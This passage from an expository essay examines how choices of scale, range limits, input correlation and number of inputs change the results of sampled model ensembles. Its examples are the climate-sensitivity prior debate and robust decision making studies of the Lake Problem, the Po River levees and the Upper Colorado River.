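so sampling that is flat in feedback covers the neighbourhood of 10 °C a hundredth as densely as the neighbourhood of 1 °C. Which ensemble an analyst gets may depend on whether a programmer happened to write the model in terms of S or of feedback.

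### The dispute over climate sensitivity

*Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) showed that this problem affected published Bayesian estimates of S. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution for the unknown quantity that leaves out the observations under study. The analyst then multiplies the prior by the likelihood (how probable those observations would be at each value of the unknown) and rescales the product so that it totals one. If the observations are weak, the result keeps much of the prior's shape.

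Lewis (2014), a critic of the paper, describes the calculation in detail in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*. Frame and Myles Allen used a simple model with two unknowns, S and the rate at which heat mixes down into the ocean. They compared it with two observed quantities, the 20th-century warming due to greenhouse gases and the climate system's effective heat capacity. In the version they presented at a 2004 workshop, a prior flat in S gave an upper bound on S more than twice as high as a prior flat in the observed quantities did. A prior flat in feedback also gave a low upper bound.

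Their remedy was to make the prior flat in whatever quantity the user wants to know. The IPCC adopted this in its 2007 assessment, which changed some results greatly. Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory had estimated feedback from satellite measurements, in effect using a prior flat in feedback. Lewis puts the 95 percent upper bound on S from their original analysis at about 3.5 °C. When the IPCC restated the result using the same satellite data but a prior flat in S, the bound rose to 14.2 °C.

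James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, two climate scientists then working in Japan, accepted the paper's demonstration but criticized its remedy. In a 2006 blog post, *comment on frame et al*, Annan praised the paper for showing that fairly arbitrary choices could lead to quite different conclusions from the same evidence. He said he would have had no complaint if it had stopped there.

Annan and Hargreaves argue in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* that a flat prior doesn't express ignorance. A prior that is flat from 0 to 20 °C expresses a belief that climate sensitivity has a 70 percent chance of exceeding 6 °C. Cutting the range off at 10 °C still leaves a 40 percent chance, and makes sensitivity more than twice as likely to lie outside the traditional range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C as inside it, which few climate scientists have ever believed.

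They also argue that the remedy contradicts itself. Suppose someone measures a quantity X once and gets 2, with a standard error of 0.5. A prior flat in X gives a 2.3 percent probability that X exceeds 3. If the person wants to know X⁴ instead, the remedy calls for a prior flat in X⁴, which gives a 7.8 percent probability that X⁴ exceeds 81. But X⁴ exceeds 81 exactly when X exceeds 3. Someone who held both probabilities would pay 0.97 for a ticket worth 1 if X is below 3, and 0.07 for a ticket worth 1 if X⁴ is above 81. Exactly one ticket pays, so that person would spend 1.04 to get back 1.

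This argument seems decisive against switching priors to suit the question, but it doesn't apply to someone who picks one scale, derives everything else from it, and can explain the choice.

Annan and Hargreaves advised using a prior that honestly represents what the researcher would believe without the data, and testing several reasonable ones. They combined the satellite data with a prior based on a survey of experts and got a 5 to 95 percent range of 1.2–3.6 °C. A second prior with deliberately exaggerated tails, which gave S a 15 percent chance of exceeding 6 °C, widened the range only to 1.3–4.2 °C. To show that this prior didn't rule out high values in advance, they combined it with made-up data pointing to a sensitivity of about 9 °C, and the range rose to 6.4–14.3 °C.

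Journals rejected several versions of the paper before *Climatic Change* accepted it, and it appeared in print in 2011. Annan announced the acceptance in *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), where he admitted that he didn't believe the choice of prior has a simple solution. He called the paper's long-tailed prior "fairly pathological" because in some economic models it makes the expected loss from any extra carbon dioxide infinite.

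Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, returned to the question with three kinds of evidence. They tried a prior flat in S and one flat in feedback, each from 0.37 to 10 in its own units. They also tried a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero, has a long tail, and puts half its probability above 5 °C. The table gives the resulting 5 to 95 percent ranges for S, in °C:

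| Evidence | Flat in S | Flat in feedback | Half-Cauchy in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last ice age | 1.0–4.2 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 |
| Warming since the 19th century | 1.2–6.3 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 |
| Year-to-year variation | 1.2–6.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 |

For the two kinds of evidence from the modern record, the choice of scale barely changes the bottom of the range but roughly doubles the top. The observations limit this effect. If an analyst samples an input straight from its plausible range without comparing the runs with any data, the choice of scale has its full effect on how the runs are distributed.

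### Where the range stops

Raising the upper limit of S from 10 to 20 °C increases the share of flat runs above 5 °C from 56 percent to (20 − 5)/(20 − 1) = 15/19, or 79 percent. The same arithmetic for the other scales, and for a lower limit of 0.5 °C, gives:

| Range of S (°C) | Flat in S | Log-uniform | Flat in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| 1 to 20 | 79% | 46% | 16% |
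| 0.5 to 10 | 53% | 23% | 5% |

The upper limit matters most when sampling is flat in S. Sampling that is flat in feedback depends more on the lower limit, because sensitivities between 0.5 and 1 °C correspond to feedbacks between 3.7 and 7.4, more than half of the widened feedback range.

Analysts often have the least evidence about these limits. Annan and Hargreaves think a lower bound of zero is defensible, since the climate would otherwise be unstable, but they find an upper bound hard to justify. In their earlier manuscript, they combined the same satellite data with flat priors that stopped at 10, 20 and 50 °C, and the three priors gave remarkably different 95 percent bounds. Every very high sensitivity corresponds to a feedback close to zero, and the satellite measurements don't quite exclude a feedback of zero, so each extension of the range adds some probability that the data can't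 remove. With no upper limit, the calculation doesn't produce a valid distribution.

Analysts tend to widen a range out of caution. In an exploratory ensemble, this usually does little harm beyond requiring more runs. But in a Monte Carlo forecast with flat inputs, an analyst who raises the upper limit to reflect greater uncertainty also assigns more probability to high values.

### Inputs that move together

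Most software draws each input independently unless the analyst specifies otherwise. With two independent inputs, the chance that both land in the top tenth of their ranges is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the two always rise and fall together, the chance is 10 percent. If one rises whenever the other falls, the chance is zero. Each input is evenly distributed in all three cases, so checking the inputs one at a time won't reveal the difference. With three inputs the gap is wider, because the chance that all three land in the top tenth is 0.1 percent if they are independent and still 10 percent if they move together.

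In the project with a milestone, distance ranged from 2 to 8 units and progress from 0.5 to 2 units a year. Suppose the managers always assign faster teams to longer projects, so that distance and progress are the same fraction of the way up their ranges. Distance is then 4 times annual progress, so every run takes exactly 4 years.

It is also plausible that longer distances go with slower progress, because a hard problem can both leave a team with further to go and slow it down. Let *u* be the distance's position in its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The distance is then 2 + 6*u*, and progress is 2 − 1.5*u*. The project arrives within 2 years if 2 + 6*u* is at most 2 × (2 − 1.5*u*), so *u* must be at most 2/9, or about 22 percent of the range. The same calculation works for the other deadlines.

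| How distance and progress vary | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Together | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| In opposite directions | 22% | 50% | 78% |

Whether inputs are independent also depends on which quantities the analyst chooses as inputs. Annan and Hargreaves's 2020 paper gives an example from research on the last ice age. Researchers had estimated how much colder the planet was then and how much less heating it received. Some of them, including Annan and Hargreaves in 2006, drew the two estimates independently and calculated S from each pair. In Bayesian terms, this method implies a prior in which high values of S go with small changes in heating. This is odd because S is a property of the climate in general, while the change in heating belongs to one period. Annan and Hargreaves doubt that anybody would choose such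 a prior deliberately, and say they didn't. It made little difference in this case, as the range for S was 1.0 to 3.8 °C, the same as with their half-Cauchy prior.

### Ten even inputs

Suppose a model adds up ten independent inputs, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The total can be anything from 0 to 10. Only about 3 in 10,000 runs exceed 8, even though totals above 8 make up a fifth of that range.

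To see why, note that by symmetry the total exceeds 8 as often as it falls below 2. The region in which ten non-negative numbers add up to less than 2 has a volume of 2^10/10!. Some of that region is out of bounds because one of the numbers is above 1. There are ten such pieces, one for each input, and each has a volume of 1^10/10!. Subtracting them gives

$$\frac{2^{10} - 10 \times 1^{10}}{10!} = \frac{1{,}014}{3{,}628{,}800} \approx 0.00028$$

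Similar calculations show how quickly high totals become rare as the number of inputs grows. To make the cases comparable, the table uses the average of the inputs:

| Number of inputs | Share of runs with an average above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.03% |

A high total needs nearly all the inputs to be high at once, while many more combinations give a middling one. With ten inputs drawn evenly from 0 to 1, 72 percent of runs have a total between 4 and 6. So an ensemble that covers every input evenly can cover the outcomes very unevenly. In 1,000 random runs, about 65 percent would have at least one input in the top tenth of its range, yet there is a 76 percent chance that no run would have a total above 8. Latin hypercube sampling wouldn't help much, because it still pairs the values of different inputs at random.

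The number of inputs depends partly on how much detail the modeller wants. A cost that could be anywhere from 0 to 10 million dollars, sampled evenly as a single input, exceeds 8 million in 20 percent of runs. If it is split into ten items of 0 to 1 million each, sampled independently, the total covers the same range but exceeds 8 million in only 0.03 percent of runs. The extra detail makes a cost above 8 million look about 700 times less likely, and nearly all of that drop comes from assuming independence. If all ten items moved together, as they might if they all depended on the price of steel, the share would return to 20 percent.

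The end points also matter more in such a sum. In *Whereof one cannot speak*, a paper on risk assessments with little data, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya thought an analyst's choice of minimum and maximum might influence the chance of extreme results, but left the size of the effect to further research. In this example, if each of the ten inputs ranges from 0 to 1.2 instead of 0 to 1, the share of runs with a total above 8 rises from 0.03 to 3.4 percent, about a 120-fold increase.

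### Searching for a neutral rule

Statisticians and physicists have proposed several rules that would spare the analyst these choices. Each removes some of the arbitrariness.

The simplest fix is to use a log-uniform distribution for any quantity that must be positive. This resolves the conflict between S and feedback because the logarithm of feedback is a constant minus the logarithm of S, so runs spread evenly in one logarithm are spread evenly in the other. It also works for van Fraassen's cubes. If their sides range from 0.1 to 1 foot, 70 percent of them have a side of half a foot or less, whether the analyst works with length, area or volume. But van Fraassen's range starts at zero, and a log-uniform distribution needs a minimum above zero. The analyst therefore still has to choose the end points, and the choice affects the result. Lowering the minimum to 0.01 foot raises the share to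 85 percent, and lowering it to 0.001 foot raises the share to 90 percent.

The log-uniform rule also leaves open which positive quantity to use. Suppose an economy grows by between 1 and 10 percent a year. If the growth rate is log-uniform, it exceeds 5 percent in 30 percent of the runs. But a modeller might instead work with the factor by which the economy multiplies each year, which ranges from 1.01 to 1.10. If that is log-uniform, growth exceeds 5 percent in ln(1.10/1.05)/ln(1.10/1.01), or 54 percent, of the runs. (The returns to research effort in a model of AI-driven software progress raise the same problem.)

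The physicist Edwin Jaynes wanted to derive the distribution from what the problem leaves unspecified. If nothing in a problem depends on the units, then people working in feet and people working in metres should assign the same probabilities, and only a log-uniform distribution allows this for every change of units. He applied the same idea to Bertrand's chord. Since the puzzle doesn't specify the size or position of the circle, the answer shouldn't depend on either, and he concluded that it had to be 1/2.

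*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) disputes that conclusion. The same symmetries can be expressed mathematically in different ways, depending on how somebody draws the chord, and Jaynes's method can produce every answer that the principle of indifference can. The analyst still has to specify the drawing procedure. For climate sensitivity, the analyst similarly has to say which changes should make no difference. If changing the units should make none, S is log-uniform, and if adding a fixed number of degrees should make none, S is flat. Jaynes's method requires the analyst to state a reason, which is better than adopting whatever scale the code uses.

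The Jeffreys prior takes the scale from the measurement instead. Its density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected data change when the unknown quantity changes a little. An analyst who uses it gets the same answer whether the model is written in terms of S or of feedback, which avoids the contradiction with X and X⁴.

Jeffreys' rule makes the prior depend on the experiment, though. If an instrument measures S with the same error at every value, the Jeffreys prior is flat in S, and in the earlier example 56 percent of it lies above 5 °C. That share falls to 11 percent if the instrument instead measures feedback with the same error at every value, because the prior is then flat in feedback. Exploratory modellers often have no measurement, and without one the rule doesn't define a prior.

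Lewis recommends a Jeffreys prior for climate sensitivity. Applied to the data in Frame and colleagues' 2005 paper, it gave a median of 2.4 °C, and a method that uses no prior gave almost the same result. He calculated that a prior flat in sensitivity raised the median by nearly half and nearly tripled the 95 percent bound. He had also found that the paper mishandled its likelihoods. Frame, Booth and colleagues thanked him in their 2014 correction and raised their upper bound under a flat prior from 11.6 to 14.5 °C. They maintained that prior assumptions were an important reason published upper bounds disagreed, and said that the case for or against Jeffreys priors should be judged on its own merits.

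For moderate rates of ocean mixing, the density of Lewis's prior at 5 °C is less than a hundredth of its peak. Lewis expects most climate scientists to find this shape ridiculous, but says they would be misreading the prior as a statement of belief, when it describes where the data are informative. Annan and Hargreaves objected in 2020 that a Jeffreys prior gives zero probability to anything the observations can't detect, and that our inability to observe something is no reason to rule it out. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know how a climate policy might fail.

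The maximum-entropy rule chooses the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, where spread is measured by the entropy, −∫*p* ln *p*. It gives the analyst a definite way to use information beyond the end points, such as the average. But if the analyst knows only the end points, the rule returns a distribution that is flat in whichever variable the entropy is calculated over, such as S or feedback, so the problem of scale remains. For two inputs with known ranges, the rule also makes them independent, so it puts the chance of both being in their top tenth at 1 percent. Even if both distributions really are flat, that chance could be anything from 0 to 10 percent, depending on how the inputs are related.

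Ferson and colleagues object to choosing one distribution in this way. They see no evidence or argument for singling out the flat distribution when an analyst knows only a quantity's minimum and maximum, because infinitely many distributions fit. They concede that maximum entropy may be the best way to represent ignorance in a single distribution, but argue that one distribution can't represent it fully, and they calculate with bounds on the distribution instead. In the climate example, if we know only that sensitivity is between 1 and 10 °C, the probability that it exceeds 5 °C could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

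In practice, many statisticians settle for trying several priors. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes José Bernardo, who favours formal rules, and Michael Goldstein, who treats priors as personal beliefs. Both recommend checking how much the result depends on the prior. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) recommends that, when a range spans several orders of magnitude, the analyst compare a flat prior with a log-uniform one and show readers the difference. The comparison can't establish which scale is right, but it lets readers see whether the answer is 56 percent on every reasonable scale or only on one.

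### If nobody reports a share

Exploratory modellers can reply that they never claimed 56 percent of runs meant a 56 percent probability, so it doesn't matter to them that another scale gives 11 percent. Nobody can trap them with a pair of tickets either, because they haven't offered any odds.

Some climate modellers take this view of their own ensembles. David Stainforth, who co-wrote the 2005 paper with Frame, and his colleagues see no reason to expect the distribution of results across an ensemble to reflect the probability of real outcomes, because the models have large known errors. They still value each run as a "what if" that can teach people about the model or the Earth. Curry (2011) quotes them in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* and agrees. She thinks too little is known about climate sensitivity to justify any of the Bayesian distributions.

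The reply works best against the objection about scale. Suppose a policy fails whenever S is above 5 °C. The boundary is at 5 °C in all three ensembles, so a modeller who reports only the boundary has nothing to correct. But the ensemble needs enough runs near and beyond the boundary. If the policy failed only above 9 °C, 100 random runs from an ensemble flat in S would include about 11 failures, while 100 from one flat in feedback would include about 1 and have a 29 percent chance of including none. More runs, or a search aimed at failures, would solve this.

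It also requires that nobody counts runs along the way. Suppose the analyst keeps only policies that succeed in at least 60 percent of the ensemble. The policy that fails above 5 °C succeeds in 44 percent of the runs if they are flat in S, 70 percent if they are log-uniform, and 89 percent if they are flat in feedback. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the policy appears in the published report, even if the report contains no percentages. A reader who notices where the dots on a scatter plot are thickest is also counting runs.

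The other three choices can affect the findings even if nobody counts anything. The end points determine the worst case in the ensemble, and a policy that never fails with S between 1 and 10 °C may fail at 12 °C. Stainforth and colleagues therefore describe the spread of today's ensembles as only a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty. Treating the inputs as independent can put impossible futures into the ensemble. The slowest run of the toy project takes 16 years, but if longer projects always get faster teams, no project takes more than 4 years. With many inputs, a dangerous combination may be so rare among the runs that the analyst misses it and reports that the policy is safe.

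## Does the sampling choice change the decision?

An analyst who tests flood defences on an evenly sampled ensemble usually hopes that another sample would have led to the same advice. This hope rests on an assumption that planners call scenario neutrality. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, define it this way: a policy's robustness doesn't depend on how the analyst generated the futures, as long as they are uniformly distributed and span a wide enough range. They find the assumption in robust decision making and several related planning methods.

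Robustness in this literature is a score for how well an option does across the ensemble, such as the fraction of runs in which it performs acceptably. Studies use the scores to rank the options, and most also list the inputs that matter most. A planner who has to pick one option may need only the ranking, but one who tells the public that a dam works in 90 percent of futures relies on the score. An agency deciding what to monitor relies on the list of inputs. Scenario neutrality could hold for one of these results and fail for the others.

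### Why scores can move without changing the ranking

In the toy project, the reserve crew adds half a unit of progress a year. Here are the shares of runs that reach the milestone within 4 years, along with those for a third option, a contractor who always progresses at exactly 1.2 units a year:

| How the analyst draws the team's progress | Team alone | Team with crew | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
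| Triangular, peak at slow end | 33% | 65% | 47% |
| Flat | 50% | 78% | 47% |
| Triangular, peak at fast end | 67% | 90% | 47% |

The crew's score changes by 25 percentage points, but hiring the crew always beats leaving the team alone. This is expected, because extra workers never delay the project in this model.

The sampling choice does change how the contractor compares with the team alone. The contractor beats the team only in runs where the team is slower than 1.2 units a year, so the comparison depends on how many runs fall below that speed. The contractor ranks above the team alone with the slow triangle and below it with the other two distributions.

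For any score that is an average over the runs, the difference between options A and B is

$$\text{score of A} - \text{score of B} = \sum_i w_i\,(A_i - B_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of run *i*, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two options' results in it. The weights can change the sign of the sum only if A is better in some runs and worse in others. Scores have no such protection, since a sample with more harsh futures lowers nearly everybody's.

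### The Lake Problem

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, measured both effects on the Lake Problem, an invented case that many researchers use to test planning methods. A town releases phosphorus into a lake that has tipping points, and cutting the pollution costs money. Each option sets how much pollution the town allows in each of the next 100 years. Options are judged on three outcomes: the highest phosphorus concentration, the share of time that pollution stays below a critical threshold (called reliability), and economic utility.

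Five inputs are uncertain. They are the mean and the spread of natural pollution, the rates at which the lake removes and recycles phosphorus, and the discount rate for economic utility. McPhail and colleagues placed futures in this five-dimensional space in three ways:

- Uniform sets cover the whole space evenly.
- Diverse sets form clusters around four widely separated points, much as a planner might run many climate models on each of four emissions pathways.
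- Targeted sets line up the inputs from worst to best and pair worst with worst, so the inputs move together.

They generated 18,000 futures in sets of 20 to 100 and tested 4,611 options in all of them. They scored each option on 11 robustness measures, including its worst-case and average performance, its largest regret and the share of futures in which it performed acceptably.

An option's score generally differed by more than 10 percent between one kind of set and another. The uniform and targeted sets agreed better with each other than with the diverse sets, whose four clusters can miss whole bands of performance. Scores based on economic utility, which varies smoothly across the space, changed less from set to set than those based on phosphorus or reliability, which jump at the tipping points. Adding futures to a set usually had little effect on scores compared with where the futures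 were in the space.

To compare rankings, McPhail and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of options and checks whether both kinds of sets put them in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so τ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For most robustness measures the rankings were very similar. The main exceptions were three measures of how an option's results are spread around their middle, such as their skewness. The best-case measure also gave dissimilar rankings when it was applied to reliability, but for a fairly trivial reason: almost every option achieves 100 percent reliability in some lucky future, so nearly all of them tie, and a drop to 99 percent moves an option a long way.

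Ciullo and colleagues later summarised this result as a ranking that stayed the same. McPhail and colleagues themselves concluded only that rankings were often moderately to highly similar, and they expect the specific results to be particular to the case.

They also infer that a planner would pick the same option whichever way the futures were chosen, and here I think τ is a poor guide, because it gives the top of the ranking no special importance. Ten options form 45 pairs. If the best two swap places and nothing else changes, one pair is reversed and τ is still (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96, though the planner would now choose differently. The lake's 4,611 options form more than 10 million pairs, so even a τ of 0.9 would leave about 530,000 of them reversed. (Many of those pairs may be near-twins, in which case choosing the wrong one costs little.)

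The way the options were found may also contribute to the stability. An optimiser found all 4,611 by searching for good schedules in a single reference future, before the different sets of futures were introduced. Many studies also use the ensemble to search for options. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examines this on the Rufiji River in Tanzania. Optimising for robustness under different groups of climate scenarios led to importantly different solutions. This matters most if decision-makers trust some groups of scenarios more than others.

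### Wider ranges

All three kinds of sets for the lake used the same plausible ranges. Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, varied the ranges as well as the shape of the distribution. They ran the robust decision making procedure four times for a reservoir system in Ethiopia, drawing the climate inputs in turn from a uniform distribution, a normal (bell-shaped) one, and an extended version of each. They treated two economic inputs similarly. They judged the alternatives by how much of farmers' water demand the reservoir meets and by net present value, the worth today of all future benefits minus costs. They scored results on each measure by regret and by whether they were good enough.

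The extended distributions gave lower robustness scores. This is expected because a wider range adds extreme futures, and adding futures cannot reduce an option's largest regret.

Reis and Shortridge also searched for the conditions under which the most robust alternative fails, and the vulnerabilities they found could change with the distribution. They advise analysts to sample from extended, uniform distributions. This is sensible for finding failures, since a narrow sample can't reveal a failure outside its range. It is less helpful to somebody who has to publish a score, because the score will depend on how far the analyst extended the range.

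The ranges chosen for the inputs can also change which option looks best. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier airport-planning experiment in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when future demand varied over a narrow range, and worse when it varied over a wide range. Flexibility is worth more when demand can vary widely, so setting narrow bounds favors the fixed plan.

### Reweighting the runs: the Po River

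Repeating an analysis under every distribution that somebody might believe gets expensive if each run takes long. Ciullo and colleagues avoid this with a method they call belief-informed robust decision making. It uses a calculation published in 1987 by Richard Beckman and Michael McKay, who had earlier helped introduce Latin hypercube sampling. The steps are:

1. Carry out robust decision making as usual, sampling the deeply uncertain inputs flat over a wide range, and store the inputs and results of every run.
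2. Write down an alternative distribution that somebody might believe, with density *f*. Call the flat density that generated the runs *h*.
3. Give each run a weight equal to the ratio of the two densities at that run's inputs.
4. Recalculate each option's score with the weights, and rank the options again.
5. Return to step 2 with another belief.

If $x_i$ holds the inputs of run *i*, $y_i$ is the resulting damage and $y^*$ is the highest acceptable damage, the probability of unacceptable damage among *n* runs is

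$$P(y > y^*) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i > y^*], \qquad c_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{h(x_i)}$$

The bold 1 equals one if the run exceeds the limit and zero if it doesn't. An option's robustness is one minus this probability.

Suppose we have a flat ensemble of the toy project, and someone believes progress follows the slow triangle. We give a run with progress *p* a weight of (4 − 2*p*)/1.5. A run with progress 0.5 counts twice, a run with progress 1.25 counts once, and a run close to 2 counts for almost nothing. With enough runs, the weighted share that arrives within 4 years is 33 percent, the same as if we had drawn new runs from the triangle.

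Ciullo and colleagues applied the method to about 115 km of the lower Po in northern Italy, where levees protect 17 areas of floodplain. They simulated floods with a 0.2 percent chance in any year, which are bigger than the 0.5 percent floods the levees are designed to withstand. The deeply uncertain inputs were the water levels at which each of 52 stretches of levee would break. Engineers can estimate these levels from the soil and the levee's structure, but not always well. In January 2014, a levee on the Secchia, a tributary, broke during a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it.

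In the flat ensemble of 4,500 runs, a levee stretch could break at any level from its crest down to 2 m below. The alternative beliefs about this level were 15 normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.3 m and means from 0.6 to 1.3 m below the crest. Planners could leave the levees alone, raise seven critical stretches, or strengthen those stretches so that water could flow over but not breach them. The limit for acceptable damage in each area was an amount that was exceeded in about a quarter of the flat runs with the existing levees.

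With the existing levees, five areas flooded. The table gives each option's robustness in the flat ensemble and what happened to the ranking under the 15 beliefs. The area numbers are only labels.

| Area | Leave alone | Raise | Strengthen | Ranking under the 15 beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Same order every time |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | Raising always first |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.69 | Raising always first, second place varies |
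| 4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.62 | Raising first if levees are weak, leaving alone if strong |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Raising first if levees are weak, leaving alone if strong |

In three of the five areas, a different option ranked first under at least some of the beliefs than in the flat ensemble. The switches in areas 4 and 5 make sense because the flat scores of the top two options were only 0.02 apart, and raising a levee helps most where it would otherwise fail at low water. Strengthening does badly in areas 3 to 5 because water that stays in the river upstream can flood areas downstream. Strengthening even threatened a sixth area that had been dry before.

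In Area 2, strengthening led by 0.06 in the flat ensemble but came first under none of the 15 beliefs, which Ciullo and colleagues call surprising. One possible reason is that the beliefs all resemble one another more than they resemble the flat distribution. With flat sampling, a given stretch breaks within half a metre of either end of its range in half the runs. That share is only about 10 percent under a belief centred on 0.95 m, and no more than about 35 percent under any of the 15. If strengthening owes its lead to those extreme cases, it would lose the lead under every belief.

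Reweighting can also leave too few useful runs. An analyst can estimate the equivalent number of equally weighted runs by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. When the belief about a single stretch is centred on 0.95 m, the 4,500 runs are equivalent to about 2,400. Changing the belief about two independent stretches at once leaves about 1,270, and changing it for seven leaves about 54. With 54 runs, a score of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.06, as large as several of the gaps in the table, though some of that error cancels when two options face the same futures. Reweighting therefore takes little extra computation when beliefs about a few inputs change, but it is unreliable when beliefs about many change together.

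Reweighting also can't assign weight to futures that nobody simulated, because there are no runs to weight. An analyst can later reweight a wide, evenly sampled ensemble to match a narrower distribution, but can't widen a narrow ensemble without new runs. This is another argument for Reis and Shortridge's advice to start wide.

The Po results look much less reassuring than the lake results, partly because the Po study has only three options. These form three pairs, so swapping the top two options gives a τ of (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The same swap among the lake's 4,611 options would barely change τ. The three Po options are also very different from each other, and each suits different places and levees.

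### Which inputs matter most

Ciullo and colleagues searched for the critical stretches using only the flat ensemble, so their results don't show whether they would have found different stretches under other beliefs. Quinn and colleagues (2020) tested the list of inputs directly in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, which studied Colorado's part of the Upper Colorado River Basin.

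Hundreds of rights holders there compete for water under the law of prior appropriation, which serves the oldest rights first. In *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests*, Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues describe how much one old right can affect everyone else. The Shoshone Power Plant holds a right from 1902 to about 68 percent of the river's median flow at that point. When the plant claims its water, upstream users with newer rights generally have to stop taking water or make up for what they take. A drought that barely affects one farm could therefore leave another without water.

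Quinn and colleagues repeated their analysis with four sets of futures:

- even samples centred on recent history;
- futures based on climate projections;
- futures based on reconstructions of the river's flow in the distant past;
- even samples wide enough to span the other three.

The first and last sets both count as scenario neutral by the usual standard. For each set, Quinn and colleagues calculated which features of the river's flow explained most of the variation in each user's shortages, and how robust each user was. The influential features and the ranking of users by robustness both differed across the four sets. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of what to monitor could vary starkly.

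This study ranked water users, whereas the lake and Po studies ranked policies. A new order of users may change whom an agency would help first, but it doesn't show that a different policy would perform best. Patrick Reed, who worked on the study, concludes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems, and that analysts should explore different sampling designs too.

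The list of inputs is sensitive to the sampling choice because the usual measure of importance depends heavily on the inputs' ranges. This measure, the first-order sensitivity index, is the share of the output's variance that we would expect to remove by learning an input's true value. The variance of a flat distribution is its width squared, divided by 12. If an output is the sum of two independent flat inputs of equal width, each has an index of 50 percent. Doubling the width of one quadruples its variance, so the indices become 80 and 20 percent.

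The same thing happens in the toy project if we take logarithms. The logarithm of the number of years is the logarithm of distance minus the logarithm of progress, and both inputs span a fourfold range (2 to 8 and 0.5 to 2). With log-uniform sampling, they matter equally. If a cautious analyst widens progress to a sixteenfold range, from 0.25 to 4, its index rises to 80 percent. The project is the same, but a manager with money for one investigation would now study the team's speed rather than the distance.

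*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) gives a strict test for this. An input is robustly the most important if its lowest index under any of the distributions considered is above the highest index of every other input. In the toy project, if people disagree about whether progress spans a fourfold or a sixteenfold range, its index is between 50 and 80 percent and that of distance is between 20 and 50 percent. Progress narrowly fails the test because its lowest index only equals the highest index of distance. If everyone agreed that progress spans at least a sixfold range, its index would be at least 63 percent and it would pass.

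*New statistical methodology for second level global sensitivity analysis* (2019) treats the input distributions themselves as uncertain. The analyst measures how much the choice of each distribution changes the sensitivity results, then improves only the distributions with a substantial effect.

The technique for ranking inputs probably matters less than the choice of input ranges. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, compared several techniques and found that they mostly ranked the inputs in similar orders, but called the choice of ranges particularly critical for every technique.

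### Outside water planning

The arithmetic behind these results applies to any model, but there is no reason to expect a model of an epidemic or an economy to reproduce effect sizes such as the lake's 10 percent differences or the Po's three areas out of five. A few water systems are also too small a sample to estimate how often rankings change in general.

Even the direction in which flat sampling distorts a score can differ between fields. *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems* (2007) discusses control engineering, where a system may deviate from its design in *d* different ways. If an engineer samples the deviations evenly from a ball of radius *r*, the share of samples farther than *ρ* from the centre is

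$$1 - \left(\frac{\rho}{r}\right)^d$$

The outermost tenth of the radius holds 19 percent of the samples if *d* is 2, 65 percent if it is 10, and 99.5 percent if it is 50. When the engineer knows the system well, large deviations should be rarer than small ones, so the flat sample makes the design look much less robust than it is.

The ten cost items showed the opposite problem, since flat sampling made a very high total look almost impossible. Both effects come from having many inputs, but the direction depends on what makes the policy fail. With enough independent inputs, a policy that fails whenever any one of them is extreme will fail in most flat runs, while a policy that fails only when all of them are extreme will fail in hardly any. An analyst therefore needs to know which kind of failure the model has before applying a lesson from another field.

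The Lake Problem results are reassuring only for models that compare options. A model that estimates a date or a total has no options to rank. It gives shares of runs and a list of influential inputs, and in the water studies the scores and the lists of inputs changed most readily with the sampling.

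## What a fraction of runs means

A fraction of runs looks like a probability. Both lie between 0 and 1, and people write both as percentages. Suppose an analyst feeds random inputs into a model of a dam, and the dam fails in 30 percent of the runs. As the number of runs grows, the share of failures approaches

$$\int \mathbf{1}[\text{the dam fails at } x]\;p(x)\,dx$$

where *x* is a full set of input values, *p* is the sampling density, and the bold 1 again equals one for a failure and zero otherwise.

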